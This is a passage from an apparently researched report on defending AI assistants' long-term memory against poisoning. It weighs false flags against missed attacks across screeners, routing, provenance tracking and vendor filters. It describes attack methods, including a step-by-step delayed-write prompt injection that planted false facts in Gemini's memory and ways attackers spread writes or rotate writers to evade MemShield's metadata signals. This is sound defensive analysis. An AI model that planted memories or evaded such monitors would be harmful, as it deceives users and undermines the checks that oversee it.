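Here *c* is the covariance, the amount by which the share of harmless entries that both checks flag exceeds the share expected if the checks were independent. A similar term for malicious entries raises recall. When a flag from either check is enough, the formulas subtract these terms instead. Correlation therefore weakens each rule's main benefit but also reduces its drawback.

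The effect can be large. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give data on patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did.

Analysts often assume independence anyway. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says they do so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how the errors of different tests are related.

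Pairing two language models is risky for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, and that they overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer.

A language model and a set of fixed rules may share fewer misses than two language models do. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, such as destructive commands. The rules missed 13.4% of them and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

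A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the full stack. When Yang gave the rules an extra set of patterns for cloud services, they missed about a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the full stack caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those cases. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate collection they weren't written for. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks, and anyone who knows the rules can write actions that evade them.

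### Confirming checks in practice

The best-documented confirming check screens actions, not memory writes. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic first has a model give a quick yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the two steps together wrongly flagged 0.4%. The slower step therefore kept only about 5% of the false flags. It also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

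One model made both judgments here, so the checks don't have to be independent for the design to work. The confirming check mainly has to be good at recognising the first check's false flags. Its average false positive rate on ordinary entries can be misleading, because it runs only on the difficult ones.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, got a better tradeoff on legal contracts. They planted instructions meant to sway an AI reviewer, had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen the contracts, and sent whatever it flagged to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This brought false positives down to zero and kept recall at 90%, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract. Even if the zero covers all 683 contracts in their own collection, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

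Their results on harmless instructions may matter more for memory, where "Always answer in French" is a legitimate entry. Haiku alone flagged 80% of the contracts containing a harmless instruction addressed to an AI system, and the two models together flagged none. Heimann and colleagues also tried accepting Haiku's flags only when its confidence was at least 95%. Recall fell to 84.4% and Haiku still flagged 65% of the contracts with harmless instructions, so the stricter threshold worked less well than adding the second model.

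A confirming design saves money only if the first check flags few entries. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and pass suspicious text to a slower check. Across six models, standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. Training them on harmless text that closely resembled the attacks reduced this to between 4% and 27%. In the running example, a first check that flagged 41% of harmless writes would send about 4.1 million entries a day to the slower check, and one that flagged 4% would send about 400,000.

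### Screening by source

Another way to reduce false flags is to screen entries where attacks are more common. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so the system can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. The system can also use this record to choose which entries to screen, which is called routing.

Suppose 5% of the example's writes, or 500,000 a day, come from untrusted sources such as emails and web pages, and these carry 95 of the 100 attacks. (The earlier example of entries by origin assumed 90.) About 1 in 5,300 of these writes is then an attack, which is 19 times the overall base rate. The table uses a first check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a confirming check with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

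| Design | False flags per day | Attacks caught per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every write | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Check every write, then confirm | 2,000 | 81 | 3.9% |
| Check untrusted writes only | 5,000 | 86 | 1.7% |
| Check untrusted writes only, then confirm | 100 | 77 | 43% |
| The same, if the confirming check upholds 20% of false flags | 1,000 | 77 | 7% |

All rows except the last assume that the checks' errors are independent. The last row assumes that the confirming check does worse on entries the first check wrongly flagged, and false flags rise tenfold.

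Routing leaves five attacks a day unscreened. Applying the first check to the other 9.5 million writes would catch four or five of them but add about 95,000 false flags, or roughly 21,000 for each extra attack caught. The extra screening is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 21,000 times as harmful as a wrong flag.

An operator can screen trusted entries less strictly, rather than exempt them, by using a separate base rate for each source in the cost rule for thresholds. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong flag, the system should flag an untrusted entry when its score is at least about 5 times as common among attacks as among harmless entries, and a trusted entry when its score is at least about 1,900 times as common. Very few trusted entries would reach that level, but a blatant attack might.

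Routing also reduces cost. Screening 500,000 writes with the cheapest hosted check in the earlier cost table would cost about $41 a day, compared with $810 for all 10 million. The confirming check would examine only about 5,000 entries, so the operator could afford a more thorough one. Even the most expensive check in that table, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5 and includes earlier memories as context, would cost about $13 a day.

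### Aegis: a language model for some writes

Aegis, the memory system in *Utility Under Attack*, checks every write with fixed rules but runs its language model only on the riskier ones, such as those from untrusted sources. If the model is at least 80% confident that an entry is malicious, Aegis rejects it. At lower confidence, Aegis stores the entry with a warning label.

This design runs the language model less often, but doesn't use it to confirm the rules' decisions. Any stage can flag an entry, so false positives add up, as they did on the harmless sentences in NotInject.

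The saving depends on the source labels being right. An attack that arrives with a trusted label, stays private to one agent and doesn't trigger the rules never reaches the language model. The language model provides most of the system's recall on direct injections, so the system could lose most of that recall if a label is wrong.

A correct label doesn't guarantee that the checks will catch an attack either. All 360 false memories that got past Aegis carried the untrusted label. The figure of 77 caught attacks in the routing example is based on attacks that the checks can recognise. If half of the attacks were plain false statements like those 360, the checks would catch only about 38.

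### MemShield: metadata first, then a judge

MemShield puts a low-compute check in front of a language-model judge. It screens memories when they are retrieved, not when they are written. Deshmukh and colleagues designed it to detect coordinated poison, where at least two memories in a batch of four are malicious. A single false entry, such as Dana's "new address", is outside its scope.

The system has three tiers:

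1. A metadata check looks at how many of the memories were written close together in time, how many share a writer, and how many share a context label such as a session. It combines these signals into a score and flags the batch if the score is high enough. This needs no language model.
2. If the metadata check doesn't flag the batch, a judge examines each of the four memories and can flag it.
3. If the judge doesn't flag it either, the batch goes through to the assistant.

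The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average, and the metadata check alone caught 99%. The full system also caught 99%, so nearly all of its recall came from the metadata check. The full system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean batches, which is a high rate for a screen that runs whenever the assistant uses its memory.

Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that sends every memory to the judge. Most of that reduction probably comes from the makeup of the test data, in which each combination of model, retriever and dataset had 60 poisoned batches and only 30 clean ones. If the metadata check flags 99% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones, about 68% of all batches never reach the judge, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

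In ordinary use, nearly every batch is clean, and the published algorithm sends a clean batch to the judge unless the metadata check wrongly flags it. It would therefore avoid only about 5% of judge calls. Using the judge only to confirm the metadata check's flags would avoid about 95% of calls, but the combined recall could be no higher than 38%, the share of poisoned batches the judge caught.

Attackers can also avoid the metadata signals. Recall fell to 87% when they spread their writes over time, to 73% when they rotated between writers, and to 47% when they avoided all three signals. Recall also depends on how much of the batch is poisoned, dropping from 100% with four malicious memories to 73% with two.

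Ordinary use of a personal assistant might trigger the signals without any attack. In the MemShield slides' worked example of an attack, three of four memories share a writer and a session and were written within seconds of each other. If a user plans a holiday in one conversation and the assistant later retrieves four memories from it, all four share a writer and a session and may have been written within minutes of each other. They would score higher than the attack on all three signals. Calibrating on batches like these would prevent the false flag but also raise the threshold above the attack's score.

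### When the source label is wrong

Routing works only while attacks arrive through the channels that the system distrusts. Gao and colleagues count user input as an attack channel, alongside tool results and messages from other agents. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied use this channel, because their links fill in the user's prompt. If attackers learned that an assistant screened only outside content, and they moved half of the example's 95 outside attacks to such links, the two checks would catch about 38 attacks a day instead of 77. An assistant can reduce this risk by labelling text from a link differently from text the user typed, but it can't easily do the same for text the user copied from elsewhere.

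An entry can also lose its origin inside the assistant. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes three ways this happens. The assistant can summarize a hostile web page, as mentioned earlier. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote, for example when a calendar shows an invitation from a stranger. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

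The paper tested defences that trace each memory back to its source. When the defences allowed actions with an inconclusive trace, 78% of attacks that went through a summary succeeded. Refusing those actions stopped all of these attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Neither policy helped when a trusted tool repeated hostile text, and 74% of those attacks succeeded.

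Checking a memory's content more carefully didn't make up for not knowing where it came from. In the paper's tests with three models, a language-model judge scored each memory for maliciousness, using a range of thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the judge stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. At the strictest tested threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions, 26% of the attacks succeeded.

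The paper's solution is to record where text came from when it first arrives, and to give anything derived from it the lowest trust level among its sources. A summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted, however harmless it sounds. In tests on eight models, none of the 192 attacks of each kind succeeded. The system controls which memories can lead to actions such as payments, but it doesn't stop a false memory from influencing an answer. It also gives text in the user's prompt full authority, so it wouldn't stop an attack from a link that fills in the prompt.

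A router could use the same inherited labels, but it would then send more entries to the screener. If an assistant has a web page open when it writes a note, it may have to treat the note as untrusted even if the fact in it came from the user. If this increased the untrusted share of the example's writes from 5% to 30%, the first check would raise about 30,000 false flags a day instead of 5,000. About 600 of the 30,000 would remain after an independent confirming check.

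### Useful facts from untrusted sources

Routing reduces the total number of false flags, but it doesn't make the screener more accurate on the entries it still examines. At a 1% false positive rate, someone whose assistant learns mostly from email would lose about as many memories as before. Nearly all the improvement goes to people who tell their assistant things directly. A good confirming check would help both groups.

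Using the source to decide what to discard can also do more harm. In Torres and colleagues' retrieval screen, a language model drops a memory containing an instruction unless its source is trusted. That would stop an attacker's request to redirect email, but it could also drop a supplier's request to quote an invoice number with every payment.

Karunanidhi found that an assistant could answer almost no questions when the memories it needed carried an untrusted label and the ranking strongly favoured trusted ones. *Utility Under Attack* predicts that the loss grows in proportion to the share of needed memories that come from untrusted sources. If that share were 10%, the assistant would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The study didn't measure the share in any real product, and it could be far higher for an email assistant than for a chatbot.

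It is safer to treat an untrusted source as a reason for another check. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* allows an action based on untrusted information if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific action. For a new bank account number, the two sources might be a company register and the bank. In a test without this way of confirming information, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks that succeeded fell from 96% to 77%.

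## What balance have vendors chosen?

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let their assistants save memories without asking the user to approve each one, and users can view and delete entries afterwards. Their help pages and security posts on memory describe the checks on new entries only broadly, if at all, and give no figures for recall, false positive rate or delay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft document the filters they sell to developers in more detail. Google's advice for these filters mostly favours fewer false flags, but customers have to measure the error rates themselves.

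### Microsoft's checks before a write

Microsoft published the most detailed account in June 2026, describing Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Copilot writes a memory, classifiers inspect the content for prompt injection and remove anything they flag as malicious. Copilot is also designed to run a "Task Adherence" check on every explicit memory write, comparing what the assistant is about to do with what the user wanted. Microsoft doesn't define "explicit", but the term probably means writes that Copilot makes by calling its memory tool. If so, only the classifiers would check memories inferred in the background.

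The second check can catch attacks that the first misses. Suppose a user asks Copilot to summarize a report that contains a hidden instruction to save a new payment address. Even if the classifiers miss the instruction, Task Adherence could detect that the user never asked to save anything. But suppose the user says, "Remember the contact details in this email", and the email gives a false address for Dana. Both checks would probably let it through, because the email contains no instruction and the user asked Copilot to save the details.

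Removing part of an entry does less damage than rejecting all of it, but it can change the meaning. If a classifier flagged the word "ignore" in "Reply in French, but ignore this for emails to Dana", Copilot might store "Reply in French" without the exception for Dana.

Copilot also records memory updates in the organisation's audit log, where security staff can search for suspicious ones. The log should help them trace a poisoned entry after an attack. It may be less useful for finding false positives, because an entry that the classifiers removed completely never becomes an update.

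Microsoft advises developers to reassess memories at retrieval as well as checking them at write time, since an entry that was safe to store can become outdated or turn out to be manipulated. In an example from its guidance on agent memory, Microsoft runs Prompt Shields, its injection detector, on memories before they reach the agent. Either check can wrongly flag a memory, so using both produces more false positives than using one.

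Microsoft's only statement about usefulness is that safe memory requires a balance between personalization, capability, privacy, security and governance. One of its design principles is that a system should write a memory only when it reflects legitimate user intent and carries a record of its origin. This would be very strict if applied literally, because many notes that an assistant makes by itself might fail the test, depending on how broadly "intent" is read.

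### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes many user controls but no check for planted memories. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a "Sources" list may appear under an answer that used personal context. Neither the summary nor the list is complete, so users can't rule out a planted memory by reading them.

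Deleting a poisoned memory may not be enough either. OpenAI tells users who want to remove remembered information to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it and any other source that contains it. If a hostile email supplied Dana's false address, ChatGPT might pick it up again from Gmail. A user can avoid the problem by opening a suspicious document in a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories.

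Gemini refuses to save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of its terms of service, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The rule concerns prohibited content, so a false email address wouldn't obviously break it. Users can view, edit and delete saved information. Gemini usually labels answers that use this information, although Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

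Anthropic changed how Claude saves memories in August 2026. Claude now adds topics during a chat instead of summarizing conversations after they end, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The older version updated its summary within 24 hours. The new one makes a fact available to the next conversation, so a slow check has less time to finish before the memory is used.

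Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the company applies "safeguards" to memory and conducts evaluations, but doesn't describe either. It is much more specific about privacy. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, so it wouldn't remember a nut allergy unless the user changed the setting. Claude won't store some information, including financial account numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

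This is a privacy rule, not a defence against poisoning, but it is one way to handle rejected writes. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn such memories on. One notice interrupts users far less than a question about every entry. But if the user leaves the setting off, Claude appears to reject later writes without notifying them. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, so the user can review the entry.

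All these controls depend on people looking at what their assistant remembers. In its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft advises users to check their memories and delete any they don't recognise, but also says that users may not realise their assistant has been compromised, and wouldn't know how to check or fix it if they did. Viewing and deleting entries therefore works better for removing a poisoned memory that someone has already noticed than for finding one.

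### How vendors have responded to reported attacks

A report to Google in December 2024 shows how one vendor weighed likelihood against harm. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from a security research blog, describes the attack. Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. The attack got around this by delaying the write:

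1. The user asks Gemini to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. The instructions make Gemini end its summary with a conditional command: if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no", save certain false facts.
3. Gemini then asks whether the user would like to learn more.
4. The user answers "yes", and Gemini treats the write as something the user requested.

In the demonstration, Gemini stored the claim that the user was 102 years old. It displayed an indicator with a link to the saved information when it saved the memory, but didn't ask for confirmation first.

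Google rated the risk as low in likelihood and impact, though its product team might still have decided to fix the flaw. Embrace The Red replied that the effect on an individual user could be significant. Both can be right, because a harm that is small when averaged over all users can be serious for the few it affects.

Google was judging a flaw's urgency, not setting a threshold, but the cost rule for thresholds weighs the same two quantities. Low ratings on both would favour a lenient screener, though less strongly if a planted memory could redirect confidential email.

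Embrace The Red recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before it saves a memory, or at least do so after untrusted material has entered the conversation. Asking only after untrusted material appears would spare users most of the prompts that teach them to click "yes" without reading, but someone who spends the day discussing emails and documents would still see many.

Google responded more forcefully to a different problem. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported that an attack could make Gemini leak saved information and the user's location to an outside website. Google rolled back the vulnerable model. The difference may be partly because a leak exposes real data at once and can't be undone, whereas a user can delete a false memory, but two cases aren't enough to show a general policy.

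Vendors can fix a vulnerability without setting a stricter threshold. After Cisco's attack, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which didn't require a classifier to recognise the malicious text.

Microsoft says that in multiple cases, behaviours reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Outsiders have kept finding flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, for example, describes a chain of Copilot vulnerabilities that included hijacking its long-term memory. Such reports show that an attack worked at least once, but they don't measure how many attacks a screener stops or how many harmless entries it flags.

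### Filters sold to developers

Developers who build their own assistants can buy a ready-made filter and run candidate memory entries through it. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields all detect prompt injection, though they mainly screen prompts, documents and model outputs. They differ in how much control they give customers over the balance between false positives and missed attacks.

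Bedrock Guardrails has four filter strengths, which the customer sets separately for each category of content. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the system first rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The filter strength then determines which ratings it blocks. Model Armor works in much the same way, but its settings are named after the minimum confidence needed for a flag, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. As a result, "High" means opposite things in the two products:

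| What the filter flags | Bedrock filter strength | Model Armor confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-confidence detections | Low | High |
| Medium and high confidence | Medium | Medium and above |
| Low, medium and high confidence | High | Low and above |

A developer who moved from Bedrock to Model Armor and kept the setting at "High" would switch from the strictest filter to the most lenient one.

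Prompt Shields has no comparable scale. For each request, it returns true or false for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the content. Microsoft therefore sets the threshold, and customers can't calibrate it on harmless memories or make it stricter for email than for the user's own words. They could still reduce false flags by screening only some sources or adding a second check to confirm them.

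The defaults are harder to compare. AWS doesn't name a default strength in its explanation of the four levels. In Model Armor, the injection filter is off by default, according to Google Cloud's reference documentation. If a developer turns it on without choosing a level, one version of the client library uses "Low and above", which Google Cloud describes as having the highest chance of a false positive.

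Sample code can matter as much as a formal default, because developers copy it. The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* originally set the injection filter to "Low and above", the strictest level. Google Cloud later changed the setting to "High", the most lenient.

The documentation for these settings gives no figures for recall, false positive rate or delay. Google Cloud describes Model Armor's risk of false positives as "very low", "moderate" or "high", depending on the level. Microsoft says that Prompt Shields' awareness of context leads to fewer false positives, but doesn't say how many to expect. For a memory screener, "very low" could mean 1% or 0.001%, which in the running example would be 100,000 or 100 false flags a day.

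Customers can measure part of this themselves. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode that logs detections without blocking anything, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "detect mode". Either mode would let them count how many ordinary memories each level flags.

Even with good measurements, an operator may find that none of Model Armor's three levels is suitable. Suppose the levels would flag 2,000, 50,000 and 400,000 of a day's 10 million writes, and the operator has one reviewer, who can check 960 entries a day. Even the most lenient level would produce about twice as many flags as the reviewer can check. The operator could raise a numerical threshold a little further, but with only these levels would need another check or more staff.

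Some of the filters' limitations matter particularly for memory. Model Armor inspects each prompt or response separately and doesn't track the conversation, so it could miss an attack split across several plausible entries. AWS warns that a developer's own system prompt can resemble an attempt to override instructions, so it tells developers to tag the user's input and have Bedrock's prompt-attack filter examine only that. Tags can't as easily separate a legitimate memory such as "Always answer in French" from an attack, because the filter has to examine both.

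Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, an addition to Prompt Shields that encodes documents and tells the model to trust them less than the user's prompts. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft says Spotlighting is off by default and adds tokens to the prompt. It could stop some attacks before they become candidate entries, since the model is less likely to obey a document that tells it to remember something. It wouldn't help much when the user asks the assistant to save a false claim from a document.

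### Reasons for leniency and strictness

Google Cloud says that blocking legitimate prompts or responses makes a product worse to use, so it recommends Model Armor's lenient "High" level for services that prioritise uninterrupted interactions. For injection detection, it suggests starting at the medium level and moving to "High" if there are too many false positives. For applications like Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, it advises starting at "High".

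Google Cloud also says that "Low and above" may suit injection detection when missing an attack would be critical, even if that means more false positives. It advises using that level with caution, and lowering the threshold for a single category only after thorough testing.

This advice concerns prompts and responses. For memory, false positives and missed attacks have different consequences. Users usually see an error when a prompt is blocked and can try again, but they may not notice when a memory is blocked. A missed attack also does harm for longer. Microsoft adds that when an attack takes effect outside its original context, defences are often weaker and investigators find it harder to reconstruct what happened.

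A vendor can use a more lenient write screener if other defences limit the damage. Microsoft (2025) describes a defence against injection in general that combines detectors, which sometimes err, with user consent and fixed rules that block known methods of stealing data. A fixed rule could stop an assistant from sending private data to an attacker's website through a hidden image, whatever its memory contained. It would be less likely to stop an ordinary email to Dana's "new address", because sending email is one of the assistant's normal jobs. The case for leniency is therefore weaker when a false memory can do harm through one of those normal jobs.

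### Figures that a vendor could publish

Anthropic has published error and compute figures for a different kind of screener. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check requests to Claude and its replies for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. The classifiers increased refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

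Their successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight check on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the study's baseline, a single classifier that read every exchange.

These rates don't carry over to memory, because the classifiers look for harmful requests, not planted facts or instructions. But they give a sense of scale, since even a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 false flags a day in the running example.

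Comparable figures for memory would include the share of writes that a screener flags, how that share varies between users, and how often people later restore or re-enter what it removed. A vendor could publish these without revealing its detection rules. Recall on test attacks and the added delay would help readers weigh the protection against its drawbacks. In its account of Copilot, the most detailed of the four, Microsoft gives none of these figures and doesn't say whether Copilot notifies users when a classifier has removed something from a memory.
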